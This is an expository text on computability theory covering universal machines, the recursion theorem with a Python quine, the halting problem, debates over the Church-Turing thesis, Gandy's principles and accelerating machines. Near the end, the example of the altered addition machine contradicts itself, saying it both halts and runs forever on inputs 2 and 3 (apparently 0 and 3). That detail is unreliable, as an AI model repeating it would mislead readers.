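### One machine for every program

So far e has been a fixed number in the normal form, but it can just as well be an input. Define

run(e, x) ≃ U(μs T(e, x, s)).

The universal function is a partial recursive function with two inputs, e and x. Every partial recursive function of x can be obtained from it by choosing a suitable e. Since Turing machines compute all partial recursive functions, some Turing machine computes this one. That machine is a universal machine, and it runs every program it is given without any change to its own table of instructions.

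Turing had designed such a machine directly. Its tape starts with the table of the machine to be simulated, spelled out in a few letters. A state is a D followed by some number of As, and a symbol is a D followed by some number of Cs, with a bare D for a blank. The table of the machine that prints 010101… begins DADDCRDAA, which means that in state 1 (DA), on a blank (D), the machine writes 0 (DC), moves right (R) and goes into state 2 (DAA). Further along the tape, the universal machine keeps a description of the simulated machine's current situation. It finds the instruction that fits, writes out the next situation and repeats. Because the states and symbols are spelled out, the universal machine can simulate machines that have far more of both than it has.

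To set up some early computers for a new task, people had to re-route cables by hand and set switches, according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*. With a universal machine, they only have to put a different text in the memory.

The universal function run has to be partial, because the diagonal function d(x) = run(x, x) + 1 has no value at its own index. For the same reason, no primitive recursive function is universal for the primitive recursive functions, which are all total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their universal function is recursive but not primitive recursive.

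### Programs that work on programs

Since programs have numbers, a program can take another program as input and produce a third. The basic case is fixing an input. Suppose a program has two inputs and someone wants the first always to be a. Tourlakis compares the change to replacing the command "read y" by "y := a". For a function defined by equations, Moschovakis puts one new equation at the top. This turns the equations for addition into a program for adding to 2:

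```
addToTwo(x) = add(S(S(0)), x)
add(x, 0) = x
add(x, y + 1) = S(add(x, y))
```

Let fix(e, a) be the index of the program that results from fixing the first input of program e at a. By the parameter theorem, fix is primitive recursive, and

run(fix(e, a), x) ≃ run(e, a, x),

where the right-hand side is the universal function for programs with two inputs. (The theorem is also called the s-m-n theorem, after Kleene's notation for the general case, in which m inputs are fixed and n remain.) Computing fix only means editing a text. The edited program never has to run, so fix has a value even if that program would never stop.

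Kleene used this to prove something that looks circular. For every partial recursive function f(z, x), there is an index n such that φₙ(x) ≃ f(n, x) for every x. In practice, this means that a programmer may write a program that uses its own index, although the index depends on the finished text. This is the recursion theorem, and its proof is very short. The function f(fix(z, z), x) is partial recursive, so it has an index k. Let n be fix(k, k). Then

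```
run(n, x) = run(fix(k, k), x)
          ≃ run(k, k, x)         by the parameter theorem
          ≃ f(fix(k, k), x)      because k is an index of f(fix(z, z), x)
          = f(n, x)
```

Moschovakis (2010) points out in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that Kleene stated and proved the theorem without announcement, in the last two lines of a section of his 1938 paper on ordinal notations.

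If f(z, x) is simply z, the theorem gives a program that outputs its own index, and hence its own text, on every input. Such programs are easy to write in ordinary programming languages. This one is in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked %r. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. (In the template, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single percent sign.) The output is exactly the two lines above. The template corresponds to k in the proof, and filling it with its own text corresponds to fix(k, k). The course notes *Recursion Theorem* give an English version, which is an instruction to print a phrase twice, the second time in quotes, followed by the same instruction in quotes.

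The recursion theorem gets its name from another use, defining a function in terms of itself. Let f(z, 0) = 1 and f(z, y + 1) = (y + 1) × φ_z(y), where φ_z is the function with index z. The theorem gives an n for which φₙ(0) = 1 and φₙ(y + 1) = (y + 1) × φₙ(y), so φₙ is the factorial function. A Turing machine's table has no instruction for applying the whole table to a smaller number, but the theorem shows that the machine can still do this. Tourlakis uses the same method to prove that a version of the Ackermann function is recursive.

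### Why no program decides halting

Let h(e, x) be 1 if φₑ(x) has a value and 0 if it has none. This function is total, since every program either stops on a given input or doesn't. The problem of computing it is called the halting problem.

Suppose that h were recursive. Then the function

g(x) = μy(h(x, x) = 0)

would be partial recursive. The condition in the brackets doesn't mention y, so the search stops immediately with the value 0 if h(x, x) = 0, and otherwise it goes on forever. Let j be an index of g.

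- If g(j) has a value, then h(j, j) = 0, so φⱼ(j) has no value. But φⱼ is g.
- If g(j) has no value, then h(j, j) = 1, so φⱼ(j) has a value. But φⱼ is g.

Both cases are contradictory, so h is not recursive, and no Turing machine computes it.

*Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions* (Carneiro, 2018) constructs a universal function and proves that no program decides halting, with every line checked by the Lean proof assistant. Carneiro worked with recursive functions because Turing machines need so much tedious encoding. The paper also notes that halting would be trivial to decide if we gave even numbers to the machines that halt and odd numbers to the rest. The theorem does not cover numberings like that, which already contain the answer, but only those that a clerk can work out from the text of the program.

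Half of the halting problem is easy, as with the decision problem, because we can confirm that a program stops by running it and waiting. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, add that some failures to stop are also easy to recognise, since a machine that returns to exactly the same situation as before will repeat itself forever. The hard cases are computations that go on forever without repeating, such as the altered addition machine, whose head is on a new square at every step. It is easy to see from that machine's table that it never stops, and a programmer could write a test for this case and more tests for others. However many tests are added, the resulting program will give a wrong answer or no answer in some case.

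The theorem rules out a single program that correctly decides halting for every program and input. It doesn't imply that any particular case is beyond all methods. For a single program and input, the answer is yes or no, so either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is right. The theorem also applies to a single fixed machine with varying inputs if that machine is universal, because its inputs include all the other programs.

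Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, as Hamkins had done in print. Hamkins and Nenu found no mention of halting in the paper. Turing proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine prints infinitely many digits, and then that none can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0. The second problem is very close to the halting problem, since one can easily alter a program to print a special symbol just before it stops. Kleene published the familiar argument about halting in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

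Turing used the result about printing to show that no machine can solve the decision problem. For each machine, he showed how to write a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0 at some point. A machine that decided which formulas are provable could therefore also decide which machines ever print a 0, which no machine can do.

The recursion theorem extends the result to almost any question about what a program computes. Suppose a program could test from an index whether the function with that index is the doubling function. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that applies this test to its own index, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and doubles its input if the answer is no, so the test is wrong about this program. The same argument works for every property that some partial recursive functions have and others lack, a result that Rice published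 in 1953. The argument doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are often easy to check.

### More functions than programs

A quicker argument shows that some functions have no program, though it doesn't produce an example. Every program has an index, so all the computable total functions fit into one list f₀, f₁, f₂, …. The function fₓ(x) + 1 is not on it. The same construction gives a function missing from any other list of total functions, so no list contains them all. In other words, there are countably many programs and uncountably many functions.

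This argument requires only that the list exist, whereas the earlier diagonal argument against the primitive recursive functions required a clerk who could generate it.

Most functions also have no program in the sense of probability. If we choose a yes-or-no function by tossing a coin for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2, …, the chance that it is computable is 0. The chance of matching a particular function at the first n numbers is 1/2ⁿ, so the chance of matching it everywhere is 0. Adding up this chance for all the computable functions on the list still gives 0.

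This count is of limited interest because it also shows that most functions have no definition in the language of arithmetic, and nobody is likely to want a program for a function that amounts to an endless record of coin tosses. The halting function is much more interesting because its definition fits on one line and people would like to compute it. The busy beaver function, which grows faster than every recursive function, is another uncomputable function with a short definition.

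### What a universal machine has to be given

A universal machine computes every function that has a program, but not h, because h has no program. The claim that a universal machine can compute anything is therefore true only if "anything" means any function that has a program.

The normal form theorem doesn't settle whether a function found in nature has a program, because the theorem is true either way. Suppose that f maps every possible question, coded as a number, to the answer a certain person would give. If f is φₑ for some e, then a universal machine with e on its tape will give that person's answers. If f is not φₑ for any e, nothing written on the tape will make the machine compute it.

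The universal machine also doesn't provide the right e for a given function. Church's function about xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ had infinitely many indices in 1936, since we can always add a step to a program, such as counting to 5, without changing its output, but nobody then knew which numbers they were. Working out a program from examples of a function's values is a separate problem, and the theorem gives no method for solving it.

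## The Church-Turing thesis and the case for it

The theorems about halting and the decision problem concern Turing machines and recursive functions. We need the Church-Turing thesis to draw conclusions from them about what a clerk can calculate with pencil and paper. The thesis is that every function calculable by an effective method is recursive.

### Church's definition and Post's complaint

Church's version of the thesis is that a function of positive integers is effectively calculable only if it is recursive. Turing's version is about machines. In a 1948 wording quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claimed that his machines can do every task that people would call "purely mechanical" or a matter of "rule of thumb". Turing machines compute exactly the partial recursive functions, so the two versions are either both true or both false of functions on numbers. They still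 differ in meaning, and people have generally found Turing's easier to believe.

A method for calculating a partial function must produce a value wherever the function is defined, but it may run forever elsewhere. In Kleene's version of the thesis for partial functions, every partial function with such a method is partial recursive.

The converse, that people can calculate every function a Turing machine computes, is easy to show. A machine's table is already a finite list of exact instructions, which a clerk can follow with a pencil, as anyone can check with the four lines of the addition machine. The American logician Elliott Mendelson called this argument "as clear a proof as I have seen in mathematics", even though it involves the informal idea of an effective method. A few early critics objected that Turing's definition includes too many functions. One possible ground is that a program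 may stop on every input without anybody being able to prove that it does. But an effective method only has to reach its result, whether or not anyone knows beforehand that it will.

Church proposed to define "effectively calculable" as "recursive", rather than present the difficult direction as a claim. Post objected in a 1936 paper, reprinted in Epstein and Carnielli's *Turing and Post on Computability* (1989). Post had independently described a worker who moves along a row of boxes and can mark a box, erase a mark, step left or right, and check whether the current box has a mark. This is very nearly a Turing machine. Post expected it to be equivalent to recursiveness, and offered the "working hypothesis" that every wider description of calculation would reduce to it. He thought Church's identification was also a working hypothesis, and that presenting it as a definition "blinds us to the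 need of its continual verification".

The complaint matters for what Church proved. If "effectively calculable" is defined to mean "recursive", then the unsolvability of the decision problem is only a theorem about recursive functions. It is a discovery about what people can do only if the identification of the two is a correct claim, and one that could have been false. Post thought that Church and others had already taken the identification well beyond a working hypothesis, and hoped that further success would give it the standing of "a natural law".

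Kleene gave the claim the neutral label "thesis", calling it "Thesis I" in 1943 and "Church's thesis" in a 1952 book. He also seems to have coined the name "Church-Turing thesis" in 1967. He thought that nobody could prove the claim, because the idea of effective calculability is vague, and that it therefore needed evidence.

### Evidence from examples and from agreement

Every calculable function that anyone has examined has turned out to be recursive. Turing began collecting such evidence in 1936 by showing that his machines can write out the digits of π, of e, and of every real number that solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. For π he used the series

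π = 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …).

The error after n terms is smaller than the next term, 4/(2n + 1), so a clerk needs at most 200 terms to get within 1/100. Turing proved that whenever a computable sequence has a computable error bound of this kind, its limit is computable too.

He also noted that a computable sequence may rise towards a limit that is not computable. For example, suppose we start with 0, run every program on its own index, a few steps of each in turn, and add 1/2^(e + 1) when program e stops. The totals keep rising but never pass 1, and a clerk can calculate each of them. In binary, the limit has a 1 in place e + 1 exactly when program e stops, so a machine that wrote out its digits would solve the halting problem. A clerk has the same difficulty, since a 0 may later become a 1 and nothing in the totals shows whether it will. The exact notion of computability therefore excludes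 a number that the informal notion gives us no reason to include.

Examples had also suggested that the primitive recursive functions were all the calculable functions, until Ackermann found an exception. Kleene therefore added a second kind of evidence, that every known way of making new calculable functions from old ones has a counterpart that makes new Turing machines from old ones. Recursion on two variables leads out of the primitive recursive functions, but neither it nor diagonalization leads out of the recursive functions. This is better evidence than a list of examples, though it only covers operations that somebody has thought of. Turing's student Robin Gandy pointed out that some genius might one day establish "an entirely new sort of calculation". Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, add that Newtonian mechanics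 lasted much longer than the thesis had by then before it was found lacking.

The other well-known argument is that independent definitions agree. Church made this argument in 1936 about recursive functions and the λ-calculus. Turing's machines, Post's systems for rewriting strings, and register machines (which add to and subtract from a few counters) then turned out to give the same functions. Every general-purpose programming language also gives the same functions if memory is unlimited. Gödel found it remarkable that computability, unlike provability or definability, does not depend on the language one chooses.

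Georg Kreisel, an Austrian-born logician, asked of this argument "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" A proof that two definitions are equivalent shows that if one is right, so is the other, but both could still leave out the same computable functions. For example, the primitive recursive functions are exactly those computed by programs in which the number of rounds of every loop is fixed before the loop starts. These two definitions look different but are equivalent, and both leave out some computable functions.

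The more independent the definitions were, the more strongly their agreement supports the thesis. The λ-calculus is good evidence in this respect, because Church introduced it as part of a system of logic, to make the notation for functions clear. Kleene recalled that no one guessed how rich it was before the research was done. It is hard to explain as a coincidence that this notation expresses the same functions as a machine modelled on a clerk. However, all the definitions work in separate steps, on finite expressions, by finitely many rules. If there is a systematic error, it is probably in these shared features, so the thesis needs a direct argument that effective methods have them.

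### From single steps to whole calculations

Church tried to give one. He considered a method that produces a sequence of expressions, each obtained from the one before by a rule, until one of them gives the function's value. If the expressions are coded as numbers and the step from each code to the next is recursive, the whole function is recursive, for the same reason that the functions computed by Turing machines are. Church then took each step to be recursive because it must be effectively calculable. But that inference is the thesis itself, applied to one step instead of many. The philosopher Wilfried Sieg calls this the "stumbling block" of the argument. According to a letter from Church to Kleene, Gödel regarded the proposal to define effective calculability by the λ-calculus as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". He seems to have accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's work.

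Turing avoided the gap by dividing the clerk's work into steps so small that anyone can see that a machine could do them.

Turing started by supposing that the paper is divided into squares "like a child's arithmetic book", and then that the squares form a single row, since the second dimension is "no essential of computation". Gandy thought this was much too brief. For squared paper, the missing argument is easy to supply. The machine's tape holds the rows of the page one after another, with a separator between them. To get from a square to the one above it, the machine counts how far along its row the square is, goes back to the previous row and counts off the same distance. If a row needs more room, the machine shifts everything after it. This is slow, but speed does not matter here. Dershowitz and Gurevich doubt more generally whether every elaborate arrangement of data that a person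 might use can be turned into a string of symbols in this way.

The number of different symbols is finite. If infinitely many different symbols could each fit in a square, some would differ by arbitrarily little, and a clerk could not tell them apart. (In a footnote, Turing measured the difference between two symbols by how much ink would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.) The restriction does little harm because a sequence of symbols can replace a single one, as the two digits of 17 do.

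The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at once, say B. Turing points out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Each newly observed square must also lie within some fixed distance L of a square observed just before, so the clerk's attention can't jump to an arbitrary place on the tape. Even a mathematician who reads "applying Theorem 157767733443477" finds that theorem, however far back it is, in a series of small steps, by comparing long numbers figure by figure and perhaps ticking off the figures in pencil.

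Turing next supposed that the number of relevant states of mind is finite. He argued, much as he had for symbols, that if there were infinitely many, some would be "arbitrarily close" and the clerk would confuse them. A clerk who needs to keep track of more information can write it down.

Finally, Turing split the work into simple operations. In each one, the clerk either changes the symbol on one observed square or shifts attention to a nearby square, and may also enter a new state of mind. The observed symbols and the current state of mind determine which operation comes next.

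The rest of the argument is mathematical. Suppose a clerk uses 12 symbols (including the blank), sees 5 squares at a time and has 100 states of mind. The five squares can be filled in 12⁵ = 248,832 ways, so the clerk can be in at most 24,883,200 situations. A table with one line for each situation describes everything the clerk will do, and a machine whose head reads five squares at once can follow it. An ordinary Turing machine can imitate that machine by reading the five squares one at a time and using its state to record what it has read. Finitely many states are enough, because there are only finitely many things it could have read.

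The finite limits are essential. Suppose a clerk could recognise a separate symbol for every number and follow an infinitely long table that replaces the symbol for n with 1 if program n stops on its own index, and with 0 if it doesn't. The clerk would then compute, in one step, a function that no Turing machine can compute. A clerk with infinitely many states of mind could also compute it. With the limits in place, special powers make no difference. Even if the clerk could tell by magic whether a program stops, this would work only on programs short enough to take in at one glance. There are finitely many of those, so the table could include the answers from the start.

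### Notes instead of states of mind

"State of mind" is an odd phrase in a mathematical definition. Gödel later objected that the mind is constantly developing, and Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, asks what these states are and why only finitely many should matter. Turing had foreseen some discomfort and gave a second version of the argument that doesn't use states of mind.

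In this version the clerk is so easily distracted that he never does more than one step at a sitting. Before leaving, he writes a note that would allow someone who had forgotten everything else to continue. For a clerk who has reached state q₂ of the addition table, it could read: "If this square has a stroke, move one square to the right and take this note with you. If it is blank, write a stroke and stop." The symbols on the tape and the current note determine the rest of the calculation. Turing combined them into one expression, which he called the "state formula".

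The notes replace something private with a text that anyone can inspect, but Turing still assumed that an axiom of first-order logic can express the rule that leads from each state formula to the next. Given such an axiom, a machine can find the successive formulas by searching through proofs.

In both versions, Turing proved that if a clerk works within the limits, a Turing machine can do the same calculation. He assumed that every effective method keeps within the limits, and supported this with examples but did not prove it. Moschovakis notes that Gandy called the analysis an "outline of a proof". The computer scientist Robert Soare went further and wrote that Turing had proved that the informal notion coincides with the exact one. Turing himself described all possible arguments for the thesis as "appeals to intuition" and "rather unsatisfactory mathematically".

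Turing's examples in support of the assumption are mostly about eyesight and memory, which suggests that a creature with sharper senses might have effective methods that we lack. The requirement that a method consist of finitely many exact instructions supports the assumption better. If a method used infinitely many states, its instructions could not list what to do in each one, so they would have to give a general rule for working it out. Applying that rule would itself be a calculation with smaller steps, and we could analyse those steps instead. On this reading, the limits come from the idea of a method that one person can explain completely to another, so better eyesight would not remove them.

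### Attempts at a proof

Around 1934 Gödel suggested to Church that it might be possible to write down axioms for the generally accepted properties of effective calculability and "do something on that basis". Several logicians have since done so.

Sieg's axioms stay closest to Turing. *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) explains that the axioms rest on two principles: a clerk can immediately recognise only a bounded number of configurations, and can change only what is immediately recognisable. Sieg's formal version uses a finite stock of patterns. In each state of the calculation, the clerk acts on exactly one part that fits a pattern. A fixed operation replaces that part and leaves everything else unchanged. For the addition machine, the part is the square under the head together with the machine's state. Sieg proved that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation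 that satisfies the axioms.

Dershowitz and Gurevich wanted axioms that do not tie a calculation to strings of symbols. They have four postulates, which in rough form are:

1. An algorithm goes through a sequence of states, and each state determines the next.
2. A state is a mathematical structure, meaning a collection of objects with operations on them, and it doesn't matter what the objects are made of.
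3. One fixed, finite description governs all the steps.
4. At the start, only operations that are undeniably computable are available.

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a simple example. Each step replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder when a is divided by b, until the remainder is 0. Starting from 48 and 18, the states are (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), and the answer is 6. A Turing machine would need many moves to find one remainder, but here a division counts as one step, as it does when someone describes the method in words. The fourth postulate is necessary because otherwise an algorithm could start with the halting function as one of its operations. Dershowitz and Gurevich proved from the postulates that any function on the natural numbers that such a system computes, starting from basic arithmetic, is partial recursive.

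Kripke's argument takes a different route. Kripke (2000), in *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem*, complained that logicians overemphasise Turing's paper as the justification for the thesis. His own proposal is to treat a calculation as a kind of deduction. It has four steps:

1. In a calculation, each line follows logically from the instructions and the data. For example, add(2, 3) = 5 follows from the two equations that define addition.
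2. The steps of any mathematical argument can be written in first-order logic with identity. Logicians call this assumption "Hilbert's thesis".
3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever follows from first-order premises has a formal proof from those premises.
4. A machine can go through all formal proofs one by one until it finds one that ends with add(2, 3) = n for some number n.

So whenever a clerk can calculate a function's values, a machine can find them too. The argument also explains why a clerk cannot always obey an instruction such as "write 0 if program x never stops". To obey it, the clerk needs a premise that implies that program x never stops. No finite list of true first-order premises implies this for every program that never stops, because otherwise a machine could solve the halting problem by searching for proofs.

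The computer scientist Michael Rabin objected that Kripke's argument is circular. The last step relies on the fact that a recursive function can check formal proofs. Somebody who doubts the thesis may suspect that a clerk can check proofs in some stronger logic by rule, although no recursive function can. The second step is also more disputable than its name suggests, since Hilbert regarded second-order logic, which generalises about properties as well as things, as indispensable. Kripke answered, in a talk that Boker and Dershowitz quote, that if the steps cannot be expressed in first-order logic, "I don't regard it as a computation at all". That comes close to making the thesis true by definition, which was Post's complaint about Church.

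Critics object that all three proofs move the question into the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theorem of Dershowitz and Gurevich does not mention effective calculability. Getting from the theorem to Church's thesis requires accepting that the postulates are true of every effective method, which is another unproved thesis of the same kind. Boker and Dershowitz add that the 2008 version of the fourth postulate is partly circular, because it uses recursive functions to specify which starting operations are acceptable. They prefer their own version, which allows only finite data at the start, apart from the objects themselves.

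Defenders answer that every proof starts from axioms. Mendelson observed that mathematicians accept the definition of a function as a set of ordered pairs, although the idea of a set is no clearer than that of a function.

The critics are right that none of these theorems settles the matter for someone who rejects its premises, but the theorems make a counterexample harder to imagine. An effective method for a function that isn't recursive would have to violate one of Sieg's axioms and one of the four postulates, and its steps could not be expressible in first-order logic. One can ask anyone who doubts the thesis which premise is false and for what method. So far, no answer has persuaded many logicians.

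In 1954 Turing discussed a closely related claim, that every systematic method corresponds to a certain kind of puzzle in which the player substitutes symbols. He wrote that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof", because its status is "something between a theorem and a definition". The description also suits his own thesis well, because the thesis combines a theorem with a definition. The theorem is that a clerk who works within the limits can compute only what a Turing machine can, and the definition is the decision to use "effective method" for what such a clerk does.

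Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, call the Church-Turing thesis an unusually successful explication, Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that serves the same purpose better. This seems right, but an explication only has to be fruitful, simple and close to ordinary use. To establish that the decision problem is unsolvable, the definition must also cover every possible method, because Hilbert would have accepted any method that worked, whether or not it fitted a definition that logicians found fruitful.

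### Kalmár's objection

The Hungarian logician László Kalmár argued in 1959 that the thesis is implausible. He counted a function as effectively calculable if, for each input, people can calculate the value in finitely many steps, "irrespective how these steps are" and how they depend on the input. He did not require the method to be "uniform", meaning the same for every input.

His argument applies to functions such as t, where t(x) is the number of steps that program x takes on input x, or 0 if it never stops. (Every program counts as taking at least one step.) No program computes t, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Kalmár in effect suggested running program x on input x while looking for a proof, by any correct means, that it will never stop. If one of these succeeds for every x, then people can calculate t, and the thesis is false. If both fail for some x, then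 program x never stops on input x but no correct reasoning of any kind can show this, which Kalmár found hard to believe.

Mendelson defended the thesis in a 1963 reply. The objection's weak point is the phrase "any correct means". Finding a proof by any correct means may take ingenuity, so a clerk can't do it just by following instructions, and the procedure is not an effective method. It becomes one if we fix a list of axioms and rules for the proofs, but then the search is recursive, so for some program it gives a wrong answer or none. Either way, t is not a counterexample. The thesis does imply that no single list of axioms and rules is enough to deal correctly with every program. But it leaves open whether people could deal with each program by finding new axioms as they need them, so it doesn't have the consequence that Kalmár found hard to believe.

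Turing had noticed this possibility in 1936. He wrote that, for all anyone knew, people might be able to calculate any given number of digits of one uncomputable sequence, but that after enough digits they would need "an essentially new method". He did not count this as computing the sequence. We have good reason to require a single method, because calculability would otherwise be trivial, since for any function and any one input, some program just prints the right value.

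Kalmár also thought it was a mistake to look for an exact definition. He considered effective calculability a "pre-mathematical" concept, and thought that what falls under it will keep changing as mathematics develops. Mendelson argued against such views in 1990, saying that the ideas behind "partial recursive function" are just as vague as "effectively calculable function", only more familiar. His argument shows that vagueness alone is no reason to treat the thesis differently from other definitions in mathematics, though it does not show that Kalmár was wrong about how the concept will change.

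### Numbers and the strings that stand for them

Church's version of the thesis is about numbers, but a clerk writes numerals and a Turing machine works on strings of symbols. This raises the question of how the symbols represent numbers. Post set the question aside in 1936, saying that he was not concerned with how the marks in the boxes stand for a problem and its answer. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro drew attention to it in 1982, and Rescorla has used it to object to Turing's argument.

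A machine that doubles the number of strokes on its tape computes 2n if n strokes stand for n. Some textbooks use n + 1 strokes for n, so that 0 is visible on the tape. With that notation the same machine computes 2n + 1, because it turns n + 1 strokes into 2n + 2. The difference is harmless because the same functions are computable in both notations.

Other notations are not harmless. Let the strings with an even number of strokes stand for the prime numbers in order, and let the strings with an odd number stand for all the other numbers in order:

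| Strokes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

In this notation, testing whether a number is prime only requires checking whether its numeral has an even number of strokes. If the numerals with an even number of strokes instead stand for the numbers x for which program x stops on input x, the same check computes a function that no Turing machine computes in the ordinary notation. Turing's clerk could make every move the machine makes.

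The new notation moves the hard part of the problem into writing down the question, because the clerk can't write 17 without first knowing whether program 17 stops. But Turing's limits on the clerk concern only how he handles symbols, not what they stand for, so they don't rule this notation out. Rescorla concludes that Turing at best showed which functions on strings people can calculate. To get a result about numbers, we have to exclude the deviant notations. The natural way to do so is to require that people be able to compute which number a string stands for, but that makes the explanation of "computable" circular. Rescorla accepts the thesis itself, but denies that Turing's work explains what it is to calculate a function on numbers.

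Boker and Dershowitz propose to exclude deviant notations by requiring that all the recursive functions remain computable. In the halting notation, even adding 1 is not computable. If a clerk could add 1 in that notation, he could start with the numeral for 0, count up to the numeral for any x, and see from the number of strokes whether program x stops.

Adding 1 is the only function that needs to be tested. Suppose that each number has exactly one numeral in the new notation and that a Turing machine can add 1 in it. A clerk can then translate a row of strokes into the new notation by starting with the numeral for 0 and adding 1 for each stroke. To translate back, he counts up from 0 until he reaches the numeral he was given. Since he can translate in both directions, the same functions are computable in both notations.

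This answers the charge of circularity, because the test uses only the function n + 1 and Turing machines that work on strings. It requires a premise that isn't in Turing's paper, that a notation for calculating with numbers must allow its users to count. The premise is easy to accept, since someone who has the numeral for 17 but no way of finding the numeral for 18 can hardly do arithmetic. The decision problem doesn't depend on this premise, because the problem is to find a method that sorts formulas, and formulas are already strings of symbols.

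## Whether the thesis also covers machines and physical systems

The Church-Turing thesis is about a person who calculates by rule. Two wider claims often go under its name:

- The maximality thesis: every function that any machine can generate is computable by a Turing machine. A machine generates a function if it produces the right value for each input that someone gives it.
- The physical thesis: a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy.

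The physical thesis implies the maximality thesis for machines that obey the actual laws of physics, since such machines are physical systems. The converse fails, because a star might do something uncomputable that no machine can exploit. Neither thesis follows from the Church-Turing thesis. If some device produced values of the halting function by a process that nobody could carry out with pencil and paper, the maximality thesis would be false, but the Church-Turing thesis could still be true.

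### Why the evidence does not carry over

Turing's argument relied on a clerk's limited senses and memory or, on the better reading, on the requirement that one person can explain the whole method to another. A physical process need not meet either condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Doyle, who pointed out in 2002 that molecules settle into equilibrium "easily, reproducibly, and mindlessly", without instructions. If the state they reach depended in an uncomputable way on how a chemist had prepared them, a laboratory could produce values that no clerk could compute. Kripke's argument doesn't exclude this either, because it treats a calculation as a deduction from instructions, which this chemical process is not.

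The agreement between definitions is also evidence only about what people can calculate by rule. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, overlooked this in 1980 when he wrote that the existence of "a most general formulation of machine" had come to be called Church's thesis. He cited as support the "large zoo" of definitions by Turing, Church, Post and others that all give the same functions. Jack Copeland, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, calls this the equivalence fallacy. Those definitions were attempts to say what an effective method is, so their agreement doesn't show that machines are limited to the same functions.

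The models of computation in Newell's "zoo" all give the same class of computable functions only because he left others out. Mathematicians have defined idealised machines that do exact arithmetic on arbitrary real numbers, and these can compute every function on the natural numbers, including the halting function.

Textbooks can give the same wrong impression. George Boolos and Richard Jeffrey wrote in 1974 that certain functions are uncomputable "by any past, present, or future real machine". This is true if "computable" means calculable by an effective method, but a casual reader will think that logicians have proved that no device could ever produce these functions' values.

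### Gandy's argument about machines

Gandy saw that the thesis needs a separate argument for machines and gave one in *Church's Thesis and Principles for Mechanisms* (1980). He used the name "Thesis M" for the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a machine can, and he defended it for discrete deterministic devices, which work in separate steps without randomness. Turing's analysis does not cover all of these devices because it describes a clerk who changes one symbol at a time. A machine might have a row of a million cells that all change at once.

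Gandy required such a device to satisfy four principles. In the plain version that Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, give, they are:

1. The device has a set of states and a fixed rule F that turns each state into the next, so that it passes through S₀, F(S₀), F(F(S₀)) and so on.
2. Each state consists of parts, which may have parts of their own, but the number of levels has a fixed limit.
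3. The basic parts come in a limited number of types.
4. What happens to any part in one step depends only on a neighbourhood of limited size. Gandy called this local causation.

The fourth principle rests on two physical assumptions, that basic parts cannot be smaller than some minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light. If each step takes a billionth of a second, light travels about 30 centimetres per step. A sphere with that radius has room for about 113 million parts if each fills at least a cubic millimetre. In a discrete device, parts of finitely many types can fill the sphere in only finitely many ways. A finite table can therefore list what happens to the part at the centre in every case, and a Turing machine can work out the device's next state by applying the table to each part in turn. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute every function that a device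 satisfying the principles can. The proof is harder than this sketch because neighbourhoods overlap and many parts may act on the same region at once.

Sieg and Byrnes (1999), in *An abstract model for parallel computations*, observe that Turing based his limits on computation on human memory, whereas Gandy appealed to physics. Gandy's conclusion therefore depends on which physical laws are true. He admitted that it fails in Newtonian mechanics, which allows "rigid rods of arbitrary lengths" and messengers that travel at any speed. He also set aside analogue devices, which use continuously varying quantities, and his principles exclude machines with a random element.

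Even for discrete deterministic devices, the theorem needs the premise that they all satisfy the four principles. Copeland and Shagrir reject this premise. In one of their examples, two simple machines share a tape and run at irregular speeds. One prints only 1s and the other only 0s. With the right timing, the tape reads 1, then 0 if program 1 halts, then 1, then 0 if program 2 halts, and so on, a sequence that no Turing machine could print. The sequence is uncomputable only because of the timing. The example is conceivable, but there is no evidence that any actual clock keeps time in this way.

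### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

Hypercomputation means generating the values of a function that no Turing machine computes. The simplest imaginary hypercomputer is the accelerating machine, a universal machine that takes one unit of time over its first step and half as long over each step as over the one before. After n steps it has used

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

units of time, so it completes infinitely many steps by time 2.

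To find out whether a program halts, the machine writes 0 on an answer square and simulates the program. If the simulated program halts, the machine changes the 0 to 1. The altered addition machine from the beginning is a good test case because it halts on inputs 0 and 3 and runs forever on inputs 2 and 3.

- For inputs 0 and 3, suppose that the whole job takes 20 steps. The 1 appears at time 2 − 1/2¹⁹, about two millionths of a unit before time 2.
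- For inputs 2 and 3, the simulation never ends, so the machine never goes back to the answer square, which still holds 0 at time 2.

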